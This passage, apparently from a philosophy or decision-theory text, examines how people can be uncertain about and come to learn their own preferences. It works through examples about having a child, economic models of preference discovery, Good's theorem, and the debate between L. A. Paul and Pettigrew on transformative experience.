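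Even if Katherine does average over possible tastes, they are the tastes she may have when she chooses from the menu. Suppose a friend knows that she herself does not want a second child today, but thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she will in a year. If the friend's utilities next year would be the same as Katherine's, she will also value waiting at 6.4, because the formula does not include what either woman wants now. To treat Katherine's choice as evidence of a hidden present preference, one has to assume that the year would reveal a desire she already has rather than create a new one.

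Dekel and colleagues leave open whether the agent foresees the tastes in their representation or only behaves *as if* she did. They were partly interested in people who know that something might happen but cannot list the possibilities. Katherine could want to wait for that reason, without any particular hypothesis about her desires. She could also want to wait because her preferences are incomplete and she does not want to rule out either future before she has settled how to weigh them. The tastes in the representation would then stand for ways she might settle the matter, rather than preferences she already has.

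## Learning what one wants by experience and reflection

Waiting a year is worth something to Katherine only if she learns about her tastes in the meantime. She can learn by experience, which economists call preference discovery. For example, she might look after a friend's baby for a weekend and notice how much she enjoys it. She can also learn by reflection, such as by asking herself what exactly she pictures when she imagines a larger family.

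### Working out where enjoyment comes from

People rarely experience one thing at a time. Katherine remembers her son's first year as the happiest of her life, but she was also on leave from work and saw her parents every day. She cannot tell from that year alone how much of her happiness came from having a baby.

Della Lena and colleagues give this problem a mathematical form. In their model of a consumer with fixed tastes, her enjoyment on occasion t is:

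enjoyment_t = baseline + Σ_i β_i × x_i,t + noise_t

Here β_i is what one unit of good i adds to her enjoyment, x_i,t is how much of it she has on that occasion, and the noise stands for passing influences such as her mood. She knows the baseline but not the βs. She estimates them by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the sum of squared differences between her predicted and actual enjoyment.

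Suppose the baseline is 0, a cup of coffee is worth 3 to her and a biscuit is worth 1. If she always has one of each, her enjoyment averages 4. But she would predict this equally well if she thought coffee was worth 1 and a biscuit 3, or coffee 6 and a biscuit −2. Any two values that add up to 4 fit her experience, and having the same snack a thousand more times will only make her surer of the total. To learn what coffee is worth to her, she has to have it without the biscuit, or at least vary the proportions of the two.

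Della Lena and colleagues illustrate the model with films, treating each actor as a good and a film's box-office earnings as a measure of the audience's enjoyment. They could not separate Daniel Radcliffe's effect on enjoyment from Rupert Grint's, because the two had appeared in exactly the same films in the data.

If the consumer has two goods together only some of the time, she can learn about each, but a surprise about one affects her opinion of the other. Suppose she has had coffee alone once, a biscuit alone once and both together once. She then has another coffee alone, and it is better than she expected by 1. Least squares raises her estimate for coffee by 0.4 and lowers her estimate for biscuits by 0.2. Her estimate for biscuits falls even though she has not eaten another one, because if coffee is better than she thought, the biscuit probably contributed less when she had both.

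The effect can also reach goods she has never had with coffee. Suppose she has tried coffee with biscuits, biscuits with cheese, and cheese with wine, as well as each of the four alone. The same surprise about coffee now changes her estimates by +0.38 for coffee, −0.15 for biscuits, +0.06 for cheese and −0.03 for wine.

### How sellers can slow or stop learning

Sellers often decide which combinations people try. Suppose a customer overestimates how much she will enjoy a coffee by 1 and underestimates how much she will enjoy a biscuit by 1, and her café sells them only together, one of each. Her mistakes cancel out, so on average she enjoys the snack as much as she expected and has no reason to revise either estimate, whereas coffee on its own would have disappointed her.

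The café can even make one of her estimates worse. If it sells her two coffees with three biscuits, her enjoyment will on average exceed what she expected by 1. With the history described above (each alone once and both together once), she will raise her estimate for biscuits by about 0.24 and for coffee by about 0.06, although her estimate for coffee was already too high.

The café can do this only if it knows what she is wrong about. A seller who does not know can still slow her learning by offering the combinations she already has most often, since she learns little from repeating them. Della Lena and colleagues compare this to online platforms that keep recommending whatever is popular. Unusual combinations speed up her learning, and in the long run she learns fastest by trying each good alone, equally often.

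Sellers sometimes gain by helping customers learn what they want. Della Lena and colleagues consider a monopolist who can charge whatever a consumer thinks a product is worth. If she overvalues one product so much that he earns more from it than he would from any other product at its true value to her, he keeps her mistaken. If he would earn more from an undervalued product once she knew its worth, he helps her discover that worth. They suggest that Microsoft did something like this by selling Word, which people wanted, together with Excel, which many undervalued.

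The film data only illustrate the model and do not test it. But the problem of separating the effects of two things that have always occurred together does not depend on the model's details, and neither does the solution. Katherine can look for times when she has one part of that happy year without the other. If she is just as happy during a long summer at her parents' house with no baby, the baby may have mattered less than she thought.

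### Why people stop trying new things

People can also fail to learn their tastes because they never try some of the options. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, studied this with 646 people on Mechanical Turk, who spent an income of 3 or 6 units in each of 10 or 20 rounds. Bread, worth 65 points a unit, was always on sale, and each of ten imaginary fruits was on sale in about a quarter or half of the rounds. Each fruit had a fixed value for each participant, between 50 and 80 points, but participants saw only a guess that could be wrong by up to 25 points (49 in some groups). Buying one unit revealed the true value. Participants received a dollar for every 1,000 points.

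Most people tried most of the fruits and then stopped trying new ones. By the end of 20 rounds, people had tried about 87 per cent of the goods on average, and half had tried all of them. About 58 per cent had tried every fruit that was better for them than bread, compared with 26 per cent of those who had only 10 rounds. Three quarters of the people with 20 rounds tried nothing new in the last five.

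People were less likely to try a fruit if it was rare, if they expected little from it or if the other goods looked attractive. Those with higher incomes tried more. In the early rounds, people often contradicted their previous choices, for example by buying more of one fruit than another after doing the opposite. These reversals became less common in later rounds.

The participants also became too pessimistic about goods they had never tried. Their guesses were about right on average at the start, but by round 20 they were an average of 15 points too low. Someone who overrates a fruit buys it and discovers her mistake, but if she thinks a fruit worth 75 is worth only 45, she buys bread instead and never finds out. Her choices will then look stable even though she does not know her own preferences.

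In the twentieth round, participants earned 95.4 per cent of what they could have earned if they had known all the values and chosen perfectly. Not all of the shortfall was due to ignorance. In 21 per cent of all choices, people bought a good they had tried when they knew that another available good was worth more.

The experiment provides good evidence about when people stop exploring, but little about how they learn their real tastes. Participants read a number on a screen that told them what a fruit was worth to them, whereas someone eating a real fruit has to judge how much she enjoys it, and her mood or the other food on her plate may mislead her. The researchers also guaranteed that there was a value to discover, so the results cannot show whether people construct their preferences when asked.

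The participants were not especially far-sighted either. Those with 20 rounds had more to gain from trying fruits early, yet in the first round they tried fewer of the available goods than those with 10 rounds. In *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025) argue that even a more rational person would never learn all her tastes, because trying something new means giving up something else. In their theory, people learn less if they are impatient, dislike risk, have low incomes or have short lives.

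Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, reach a similar conclusion about a decision-maker who updates her beliefs perfectly and takes into account the future value of what she learns. They discuss sellers and central banks, not tastes, but their model also fits someone deciding how many hours a week to play the piano. Suppose x hours give her an average enjoyment of 1 + 2x, from which the effort takes away x²/2. Two hours would be best, with a net value of 5 − 2 = 3. If she believes that her enjoyment is 2 + x, however, she will think one hour is best and expect an enjoyment of 3 from it, which is what she gets on average. Her experience then gives her no reason to change her mistaken belief, and she settles for a net value of 2.5.

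She could find her mistake by varying her hours. But once she is fairly confident, she stops making small variations because she expects to learn too little of use from them. Kaji and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, someone who gives the future any less weight than the present will never learn the true relationship if she acts optimally. In such cases, a person can be rational and still remain partly ignorant of her tastes.

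### Whether enjoyment is evidence of what one values

So far, we have assumed that a person learns what something is worth to her by noticing how much she enjoys it. But people sometimes enjoy things without concluding that they value them. Someone who takes a drug and feels wonderful may think that the drug has interfered with her feelings. One way to make sense of this is to treat enjoyment as evidence about a person's values, distinct from the values themselves. Like other evidence, it can mislead, and she can discount it if she has another explanation.

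Suppose a man thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he values hurting people. He also thinks there is an independent 20 per cent chance that he has an inborn reaction that would make hurting people pleasant whether he valued it or not. Then he notices that he enjoys hurting people. If either cause would be enough to produce the pleasure, and nothing else would, his credence that he values hurting people should rise to 0.2 / 0.36, or about 56 per cent. If he later learns that he does have the inborn reaction, it should fall back to 20 per cent.

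This sadist has explained his pleasure by a cause that has nothing to do with his values, so when he refrains from hurting people he is not weighing one value against another. One could object that he does value hurting people and refrains only because he values their welfare more, as a dieter refuses a cake she would like to eat. The two accounts differ about a harmless case, such as a realistic game. If he values both hurting people and their welfare, the game gives him what he wants without anyone getting hurt, whereas if he has only an inborn reaction, it gives him a pleasure he may not care about.

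The reply does not explain why the inborn reaction should not count as one of his values. Perhaps he calls it alien because he disapproves of it, not because of anything he has learned about its cause. Two people could take the same drug and understand equally well how it works, yet one might say she loves it and the other that it distorts her feelings. Knowing what causes a pleasure therefore does not settle whether it reveals a value. A person also needs a view about which of her reactions to trust, and she may be unsure about that too.

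Another objection concerns rats, which normally avoid strong salt but come to like it when their bodies lack it. If values are whatever rewards reveal, the rats' values seem to have reversed, but it is more natural to say they valued a healthy balance of salt all along. A defender of the view can agree, by attributing whatever values most simply explain the rewards over time. One constant aim explains the rats' behaviour in both conditions, so their values did not change. If no constant aim explained a person's feelings before and after she grew old, it would be simpler to say her values had changed.

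It is reasonable to interpret feelings that come and go by looking for a constant desire that explains them simply, but more than one desire may explain them equally simply. Suppose Katherine longs for another baby when her son is happily playing with friends, but not when he is ill and clings to her. She might have a constant desire to be needed, which she might be able to satisfy without having another child. Or she might have a constant desire for a second child that she notices only when she has time to think. To find out which, she would need to see how she feels when she has time to think and someone other than her son needs her.

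### The questions a person asks herself

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that a person's values are found partly in how she divides her options. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer cares about the rule against mixing meat and dairy, and feels nothing when she breaks it. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than, say, "spicy or mild?" She also still counts her days from sunset. According to Aronowitz, Masha is ambivalent because part of her still holds the old values.

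Aronowitz concludes that such divisions can hold values of their own, and are not only tools for getting what one values, because some of them do not follow from what people currently want. She grants that they would be only tools for a machine designed to walk through hedge mazes. Its designer would first decide what it should achieve and then choose a suitable map, which would include the height of the hedges only if the machine had to trim them. But people also get their divisions from other sources, such as language. In an experiment Aronowitz cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers pressed it more often when something changed direction, where French tends to use a new verb and German does not.

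The way people sort their options affects what they do. Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single and double panes. He knows that visible coatings matter more to birds' safety than the number of panes, but it does not occur to him to sort the windows by coating. Aronowitz thinks he too is ambivalent, and could resolve this either by thinking more about birds or by caring less about them.

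It is less clear that dividing options in a certain way is a kind of valuing. Many adults still think of the year as starting in September, long after leaving school, without valuing anything about school. And asking "meat or dairy?" does not express a preference for either, or even for keeping them apart. Aronowitz notes that she found no experiments on whether people's former values survive in how they divide possibilities. A more cautious conclusion is that these habits are evidence of what a person values, and that she may overlook this evidence if she attends only to her feelings. If Katherine keeps sorting houses by whether they have a room for another child, that is worth noticing, though it might only be a habit from when she was sure she wanted one.

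### Good's theorem

Reflection can be useful even if it provides no new experience. The usual starting point is a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, which implies that a rational person never expects to lose by obtaining free information before she chooses. If e stands for the different things she might learn and a for her options, then:

Σ_e P(e) × max_a EU(a | e) ≥ max_a EU(a)

The left side is the average value of learning first and then choosing the best option, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side cannot be smaller, because she could always ignore what she learned and make the choice she would have made anyway.

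The theorem applies to Katherine's utility function if she treats it as an unknown fact. If a friend could tell her for free which utility function was hers, the expected value of her decision would rise from 4 to 6.4, the value she put on waiting until she knew. But she would gain nothing from evidence if her credence that she prefers her present family were sure to stay above 2/7, because she would make the same choice anyway.

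London and Mohseni list the theorem's conditions. The information must be free, and the agent's choice must not affect how likely the relevant facts are. She must expect to respond rationally to what she learns, and her credences must be precise and meet some technical requirements. The guarantee can also fail if other people react to her learning something. For example, a wine merchant may raise the price of a wine if he sees a customer discover that she loves it.

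### Splitting an option into parts

Good's theorem assumes that Katherine already knows which possibilities to consider. London and Mohseni study what happens when she thinks of new ones. In their model, she starts with her best option, A, and notices that there are two ways of carrying it out. After reflection, these will have utilities u₁ and u₂. If q is her credence that A would turn out the first way, they assume that the utility she now assigns to A is the average she expects to assign to it after reflection:

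U(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

Here E means the average over everything she might conclude. This assumption, which they call the refinement reflection principle, rules out her already expecting A to look better or worse overall once she has thought about it. They also assume that u₁ and u₂ might differ, and that both ways of carrying out A are possible. Their theorem is that she can then expect to gain by reflecting:

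E[max(u₁, u₂)] > U(A)

The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is at least as great as any average of them, and is greater if they differ. London and Mohseni conclude that a rational agent should refine her values before maximising expected utility.

Suppose Katherine has never considered what she would do about work if she kept her family as it is. She then realises she could go back full-time or stay part-time. One of these would be worth 7 to her and the other 1. Without further thought she would be equally likely to end up with either, so the average is 4, as before. If she works out which is worth 7 and picks it, she gains 3.

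London and Mohseni describe this as the value of learning about one's values, but the gain may not come from self-knowledge. To test this, we can vary what Katherine learns and whether she can act on it. The table shows the value she can expect after reflecting, if a second child is still worth 2.4 on average. In the last column, her employer decides her hours, and both options are equally likely.

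| What reflection involves | She chooses her hours | Her employer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| She notices the two ways of working and knows at once that full-time is worth 7 and part-time 1 | 7 | 4 |
| She notices them and works out which is worth 7 and which is worth 1 | 7 | 4 |
| She learns that both are worth 7 or that both are worth 1, which she thought equally likely | 4.7 | 4.7 |

In the first row, she was never unsure how much she would like either way of working, but she had not noticed that there were two. London and Mohseni's theorem still applies because it requires only that the parts might differ in value. The whole gain of 3 comes from being able to choose between them.

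In the second row, she gains only if she knows which hours she prefers and can choose them. If she could choose but did not know which she preferred, each would be worth 4 on average, so she would gain nothing by choosing.

In the third row, she learns only about herself. She finds out how much utility she would get from keeping her family as it is, and switches to having a second child if that utility is 1. Her expected utility is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 4.7, whoever decides her hours. London and Mohseni's theorem does not cover this case, because the two parts never differ, but the gain of 0.7 follows from Good's theorem, with her utility as the unknown fact.

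So their theorem is mainly about finding better options. One of their examples supports this reading. An arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, until they realise that the arborist mostly wants the seeds and the baker mostly wants the rind. Each can then have nearly everything they want. Both may have already known what they wanted the orange for, and only failed to notice that they could divide it that way.

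The gain disappears if the person cannot choose between the parts. Katherine can divide "having a second child" into having a baby who sleeps well and having one who does not. She clearly prefers one to the other, but she cannot choose which she gets, so drawing the distinction gives her no better option. The gain also depends on when she would otherwise have noticed a distinction. If she was going to compare full-time and part-time work before her leave ended anyway, and would then have picked the better one, keeping her family as it is was already worth 7 to her, and she would gain nothing by making the comparison now.

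The theorem also assumes that the judgements she reaches after reflection are the right ones to act on. The students who wrote down reasons before choosing a poster were less satisfied weeks later than those who did not. Someone who expects reflection to distort her judgement in this way should not treat her later judgement as an improvement on her present one, even if the two agree on average.

### Avoiding a trade-off

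Reflection may help most when a person has two values and does not know how to weigh them. Suppose that telling the truth to the friend who sings terribly scores 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness, while keeping quiet scores 3 and 6. Which is better depends on how much honesty matters compared with kindness, and there may be no answer to that. But telling him could mean doing so in front of others (8 and −3) or gently in private (8 and 7). Telling him gently in private is better than keeping quiet on both values, so the person no longer needs to weigh honesty against kindness.

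London and Mohseni prove that reflection has some chance of ending a conflict in this way, as long as the agent does not rule out finding an option that is better by both standards. The result is useful because it also holds for incomplete preferences, where the agent has no hidden weighting to discover. But the chance could be very small. Katherine can think of many ways to have a second child, such as waiting until her son is older, but none of them also keeps her family at three.

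### When to stop thinking

Reflection takes time and effort. London and Mohseni consider an agent who gives up a fixed amount of value to draw each new distinction and expects to gain less from each one than from the last. She should continue as long as she expects to gain at least as much from the next distinction as she gives up. If she expects gains of 3, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.2 from four successive distinctions, and gives up 0.4 for each, she should draw three and then stop. Her expected net gain is 4.7 − 1.2 = 3.5.

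The rule can fail if the gains do not steadily shrink. Suppose the first distinction would be worth only 0.2 but lead to a second worth 3. An agent who looked only one step ahead would never start, although she would gain 3.2 and lose 0.8 by drawing both. Thinking about one's desires may often be like this. Katherine could go over her daydreams for weeks and learn very little before she notices that the baby in them is always her son.

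She also has to estimate the value of a distinction she has not yet thought of. Making that estimate takes time, so she seems to need to decide how long to spend on it, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on. The economist Barton Lipman studied this regress of deciding how to decide. It resembles the regress in which Katherine doubts her credences about her preferences, then doubts those doubts. But averaging over a few levels of doubt takes no time in theory, whereas each level of deliberation does, so a person who tried to finish deliberating at every level would never act.

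A rough limit on the stakes is often enough to stop the regress of thinking about how long to think. If two jams cannot differ by more than 1 in value to a shopper, no amount of thought, including thought about how long to think, can gain her more than 1. If each step of thought loses her 0.4, three steps would lose her 1.2, which is more than she could gain. She can therefore see that an hour of thought would be too long without working out the best time to stop.

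This does not fully resolve the regress, because she has to accept the limit without first calculating whether finding it was worth the effort. But she can follow a sensible habit, such as spending a few seconds on small choices, without having derived it. The habit is rational in the sense that it serves her well, even if she has never shown that it is the best one.

Katherine's decision is harder because the stakes are high and delay becomes riskier over time. Another month of reflection makes little difference now, but she becomes less likely to conceive as she gets older. If she keeps reflecting until, by some cautious estimate, further thought is no longer worth the delay, she may no longer be able to have a second child, whether or not she wants one.

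## Choosing an experience whose value cannot be known beforehand

Katherine already has one child, which helps her imagine having another. Her sister Helen, who has no children, can babysit, read books and talk to parents, but the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that she can learn what having her own child would be like only by having one, after she has made the choice. Paul developed the argument in *Transformative Experience* (2014) and applied it to parenthood in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015).

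### Paul's argument

Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it. Her model is Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When Mary first sees red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that an ordinary person in Mary's position could not predict whether the sight would delight or frighten her, or how intensely. Paul says that trying a new food, such as the Australian spread Vegemite, can be transformative in the same way.

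Applied to Helen, the argument runs as follows:

1. Helen wants to decide by what having a child would be like for her. (Paul calls this the "subjective value" of having one.)
2. To decide rationally, she must give each outcome at least an approximate value.
3. She cannot know what having a child is like until she has one.
4. She therefore has no rational basis for giving that outcome a value.
5. So she cannot rationally choose to have a child on this basis, and she cannot rationally choose to remain childless on it either.

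Helen might guess the right value, but Paul thinks a lucky guess would not make her choice rational. She also could not use a rule for decisions under ignorance, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, because such rules require values even though they don't require probabilities. The argument does not apply to someone who wants a child only to have an heir, since she can decide without knowing what parenthood feels like.

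Pettigrew notes that Paul challenges the deliberative reading of decision theory, not the preference-first reading. In *Transformative Experience* (2024), a survey of the debate, Villiger reports Paul's reply that someone who cannot grasp what an outcome is like has no real preferences about it either.

Paul suggests that Helen should instead ask whether she wants to *discover* what parenthood is like. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, finds this sensible for someone wondering whether to taste a durian fruit. But "I had a child because I wanted to know how it felt" would usually sound frivolous. Villiger also describes a problem of consistency. If the unknown value of an experience can outweigh everything else Helen knows about it, it can presumably outweigh the value of discovery too.

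### Splitting each state of the world

Pettigrew replies that Helen can treat the utility she does not know as an unknown fact about the world. His blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* introduced the idea with the example of a room in which a visitor will either gain or lose £5. The visitor could say that she does not know the utility of going in, or she could distinguish two possible states of the world, one for each result, and know the utility of going in under each.

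Pettigrew applies the same method to a bet on a coin. If it lands heads, Helen wins a piece of toast with Vegemite, which she has never tasted, and if it lands tails, she loses £1. The method has five steps:

1. List the ordinary states of the world, which are heads and tails.
2. List the utility functions she might have. Suppose the toast is worth either 5 or −3 to her, and losing £1 is worth −1 in both cases.
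3. Split each state according to which of these functions is hers.
4. Give each outcome the utility it has under the function named in that state.
5. Assign a credence to each of the new states and calculate expected utility as usual.

If her credence that she would like Vegemite is 0.6, and the coin is fair, the result is:

| State | Credence | Utility of betting |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she would like Vegemite | 0.3 | 5 |
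| Heads, and she would dislike it | 0.2 | −3 |
| Tails, and she would like it | 0.3 | −1 |
| Tails, and she would dislike it | 0.2 | −1 |

The bet has an expected utility of 1.5 − 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4, so Helen should take it. The calculation uses the averaging rule again, and the fourth step makes the assumption about value under a hypothesis that Nissan-Rozen questions. Pettigrew adds the claim that Helen can use the rule without knowing what the experience is like.

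She only has to list the possible utilities, which are numbers, and not the possible tastes. The blog post concedes that she cannot list the tastes, since online descriptions of Vegemite range from "a little bit of salty heaven" to a rusty nail soaked in salt water, and the real taste may be unlike anything she has tried. But she can narrow the range of utilities, because Vegemite will not be worse than severe pain or as good as seeing someone she loves happy. Bykvist similarly argues that a person can have evidence about how much she would like being a vampire without knowing what it is like.

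This seems right about Vegemite. For parenthood, Paul doubts that anyone can reasonably narrow the range. The range is much wider than for Vegemite, and the average can depend heavily on how bad the worst cases are.

### What other people's reports can show

Helen can base her credences on the reports of people who have had the experience. Pettigrew imagines a survey of a large random sample from a population that includes Helen. Seventy per cent of the respondents assign a high utility to being a parent, and 30 per cent assign a low one. If Helen has no other evidence, she might reasonably have a credence of 0.7 that she would value being a parent highly.

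Suppose that a high utility is 10, a low one is −20, and remaining childless is worth 0. Then:

EU(having a child) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

She should have a child, though only just. If the low utility were −25, the expected utility would be −0.5, and she should not have one. So she needs to know how much the satisfied parents gain and how much the others lose, as well as which group is larger.

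The respondents may not be candid, since parents are often under pressure to say they are glad they had children. Helen can correct for this if she can estimate the size of the effect. Suppose everyone who values parenthood highly says so, but 40 per cent of the other parents also claim to value it highly. If 70 per cent report a high value, only 50 per cent really have one, because 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. The expected utility of having a child then falls to −5.

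She must also decide which parents resemble her. In a blog post, Pettigrew compares her to a doctor who knows how often a drug works in several groups of patients but not which group her own patient most resembles. This difficulty arises in almost any use of statistics about other people.

Utilities measured by gambles also cannot be compared between people, so when a stranger reports a "high" utility, Helen does not know where it falls on her own scale. She would learn more from knowing what parents would give up to have a child. If people who share her other tastes say that having a child was worth more to them than ten years of uninterrupted sleep, she can compare having a child with something she knows.

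### Whether such a choice is Helen's own

Paul's main objection to relying on surveys is that it makes the choice inauthentic. She thinks people want to make such decisions from their own point of view, by imagining each future and assessing how they would respond to it. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), she describes the missing value as "a hole" in the person's model of how to decide. To her, filling it with a statistic about strangers is like obeying a moral code or social group whose values one does not share.

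Pettigrew answers that Helen uses the survey as evidence about herself. If she learned that the respondents differed drastically from her in all their other values, she would stop relying on the 70 per cent figure. Someone who merely deferred to the majority would have no reason to stop.

According to Villiger, Paul accepts that a choice relying on testimony can sometimes be rational, but thinks it usually still lacks authenticity. Paul makes an exception where science can predict a person's response very accurately, as when someone authentically refuses heroin without trying it. This exception weakens her objection. If nearly conclusive statistics about other people can replace Helen's imagination, it is hard to see why weaker statistics could not also guide her, though with less confidence.

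Still, Paul is right that something is missing. Like Issa, who fetches ice cream because her roommate says she wants it, Helen could accept the prediction and feel no desire to have a child. That gives her a reason to look for other evidence as well, but it does not show that she would be wrong to use the survey. Villiger proposes combining testimony with reflection on one's past and present desires.

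### Shunning the unknown

In *Neophobia* (2015), John Collins argues that Pettigrew's reply leaves out a reasonable attitude, since a rational person may prefer a known outcome to an unknown one of equal expected value, or the reverse. Suppose Helen is choosing between a familiar dish worth 5 to her and a new one equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. Both have an expected value of 5, so Pettigrew's method requires her to be indifferent between them. If the restaurant takes a few pence off the new dish, the method requires her to order it.

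If her utilities come from her choices between gambles, they already reflect her attitude to ordinary risk, so a dislike of such risk doesn't explain why she refuses the new dish. She might happily toss a coin between two familiar dishes worth 0 and 10 and still refuse the new one, even though averaging treats the two cases alike.

A defender of averaging could say that the diner dislikes novelty itself. If eating something unfamiliar makes her anxious, and this lowers her enjoyment by 1, the new dish averages 4 and she should avoid it. This explanation is less convincing if she feels no anxiety and hesitates only because she does not know what the dish is worth to her.

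Collins looks instead to theories like Levi's, on which utilities can be indeterminate. If 0 and 10 are both permissible utilities for the new dish, each dish is best under one of them, so the diner may choose either. Explaining a definite preference for the familiar dish would require a further rule, such as choosing the option with the better worst case.

Such a rule is reasonable when she has almost no evidence. It is harder to defend once she has good testimony, because she would have to refuse the new dish even if 99 out of 100 people with her tastes loved it. It also ignores what she could learn by trying the dish. If she expects to eat at the restaurant often, trying it once may improve many later dinners.

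### When risk is part of the value

Pettigrew's method requires numerical utilities, and in a 2019 book he obtains them from choices between gambles. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell, 2023) argues that this cannot work if risk is part of what makes an experience valuable. Its main example is mountaineering. Climbers do not want to be injured, but many would not feel the same sense of achievement after a climb with no danger.

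To measure how much a climber values reaching the summit of Everest, one asks which gamble she finds as good as reaching it *for certain*. But she does not want a guaranteed summit. Reaching the top when she might have failed could matter far more to her, and this question does not measure how much she values that.

The obvious fix is to describe the outcome as "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb". Randell objects that this still guarantees that the climber overcomes the danger, so the risk was not real. One could answer that a climber who is safely home knows both that she succeeded and that she might have died, so she can evaluate that outcome. But the gamble method requires offering the outcome at any probability, and it is hard to make sense of a 99 per cent chance of surviving a climb that had a 50 per cent chance of killing her.

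Another reply is that Helen does not have to measure anything, because experienced people's reports already include the value they place on risk. Randell answers that defenders of Pettigrew's approach must then supply a way to determine those people's utilities without using gambles. Someone who relies on such reports may also overlook the risks and prepare for them badly.

The objection is to a way of measuring utility, not to averaging. If Helen can judge directly how strongly she would value something, as the deliberative reading allows, she can still average those judgements. The objection also has little to do with novelty, since an experienced climber would face the same problem. Risk does not always add value. Randell accepts that the danger to a child is simply a bad thing about becoming a parent.

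### How people say they would decide

Paul's argument assumes that people choose mainly by what an experience would be like. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, tested this by asking people on Mechanical Turk to imagine deciding whether to have a child. Participants rated the importance of six considerations from 0 to 10. Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021), in *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, repeated the question with 100 childless adults aged 18 to 40. The average ratings were similar:

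| Consideration | Reuter and Messerli (53 non-parents) | Chituc and colleagues (100 non-parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing it with one's partner | 8.66 | 9.27 |
| Costs and other external factors | 8.26 | 8.95 |
| Fit with one's goals in life | 7.85 | 8.70 |
| What being a parent would feel like | 7.68 | 8.01 |
| Being happy to change as a person | 6.43 | 7.51 |
| Reading about the pros and cons | 5.45 | 6.96 |

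Reuter and Messerli turned each person's ratings into weights that add up to 1. On average, what parenthood would feel like had a weight of only 0.17. They argue that a person can choose rationally without knowing this value if the other considerations are decisive. In one of their examples, the partner's wishes have a weight of 0.4, costs 0.35 and the unknown feeling 0.25. If the partner strongly wants a child and the costs are evenly balanced, having a child scores 0.575 and not having one 0.175. Even if the feeling counted entirely against having a child, not having one would still score lower, at 0.425.

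They went through all 32 ways in which the five considerations other than the unknown feeling could count wholly for or wholly against having a child, without asking which way each one pointed for their participants. On average, the unknown feeling could not change the decision in about 65 per cent of these combinations. This figure is not an estimate of how many people choose rationally, because the combinations may not be equally common and real considerations are rarely so one-sided.

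The calculation also limits how much the unknown feeling can matter. A person can rate its importance 7 out of 10 without knowing how wonderful or terrible it might be. Villiger defends Paul's view that the feeling's value could be extreme enough to outweigh everything else.

Chituc and colleagues instead attribute the low weight to people's tendency to give less weight to things they find hard to evaluate, even things they care about. Someone who knows nothing about diamonds, for example, may choose one by size because he cannot judge clarity. To test this explanation, the researchers asked participants to imagine spending 24 hours in a possible future as a parent and returning with vivid memories. Seventy-six per cent said they would go, and 91 per cent of those said they would pay to do so. The median price was $150, but a few very large offers raised the mean to $137,450. Among people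 who wanted children but were unsure, 96 per cent would go, compared with 47 per cent of those who were certain they did not want any.

This is good evidence that people care what parenthood would be like, though the prices are hypothetical and some participants may have liked the idea of time travel. A later paper, *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (2024), reports further results supporting the same explanation. But wanting the information does not show that choosing without it is irrational. In the survey example, Helen's expected utility would rise from 1 to 7 if she could first learn her utility for parenthood, since she would then have a child only if that utility was 10. An agent who averages over the possible utilities would therefore also pay for the trip.

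People may also be no worse at predicting how they will feel about transformative experiences than about familiar ones. Villiger reports that a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022) found no difference. People could still be poor at predicting both, but the finding counts against treating parenthood as a special case.

### When the experience changes what one values

Even if Helen could predict exactly what parenthood would be like, it might change her values, so she would have to choose which values to decide by. Pettigrew proposes that she take a weighted sum of the utilities that her past, present and future selves assign to an outcome: U(outcome) = Σ_j β_j × u_j(outcome), where u_j is her utility function at time j and β_j is the weight she gives it. Suppose she now values time with friends more than family life, so that adopting a child is worth 2 to her and not adopting is worth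 6. If she adopts, she will come to value it at 8, but if she does not, her values will stay the same. If she ignores her past selves and the weights add up to 1, she should adopt only if her present self's weight is below one third. Pettigrew does not settle what the weights should be. If Helen gives more weight to selves who resemble her present one, she need not vote today for a party she despises now but may support in old age. But she may then reject parenthood merely because it would change her, which Pettigrew thinks would be a mistake. She cannot easily settle the weights by asking which values she wants to have, because becoming a parent may change that answer too.

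## Whether desires are hidden facts to be discovered

Pettigrew's method assumes that each of Helen's selves has definite values, even if she cannot decide how much each self should count. Models of preference uncertainty likewise assume that Katherine either already wants a second child or does not, and that her credence of 0.6 is about which is true. Philosophers who ask what makes a desire a desire for one thing and not another disagree about whether she could be wrong about what she wants. Some doubt that there is a definite fact about what she wants before she puts her desire into words.

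### Russell on discomfort

The theory of desire in Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) leaves more room than most for people to be wrong about what they want. Russell called desire "a push, not a pull", and thought it started with discomfort. He rejected the ordinary view that desire is an attitude towards something imagined, so that someone who wants an apple has an apple in mind and acts to get it. He defined discomfort as the property a sensation or other mental event has when it causes movements likely to end it. The movements continue until some state of affairs brings rest. Russell called the whole series a "behaviour-cycle" and the result that ends it the cycle's "purpose", which the animal desires for as long as the cycle lasts. A dog that searches until it has eaten and then lies down wanted food, whether or not it ever thought of food.

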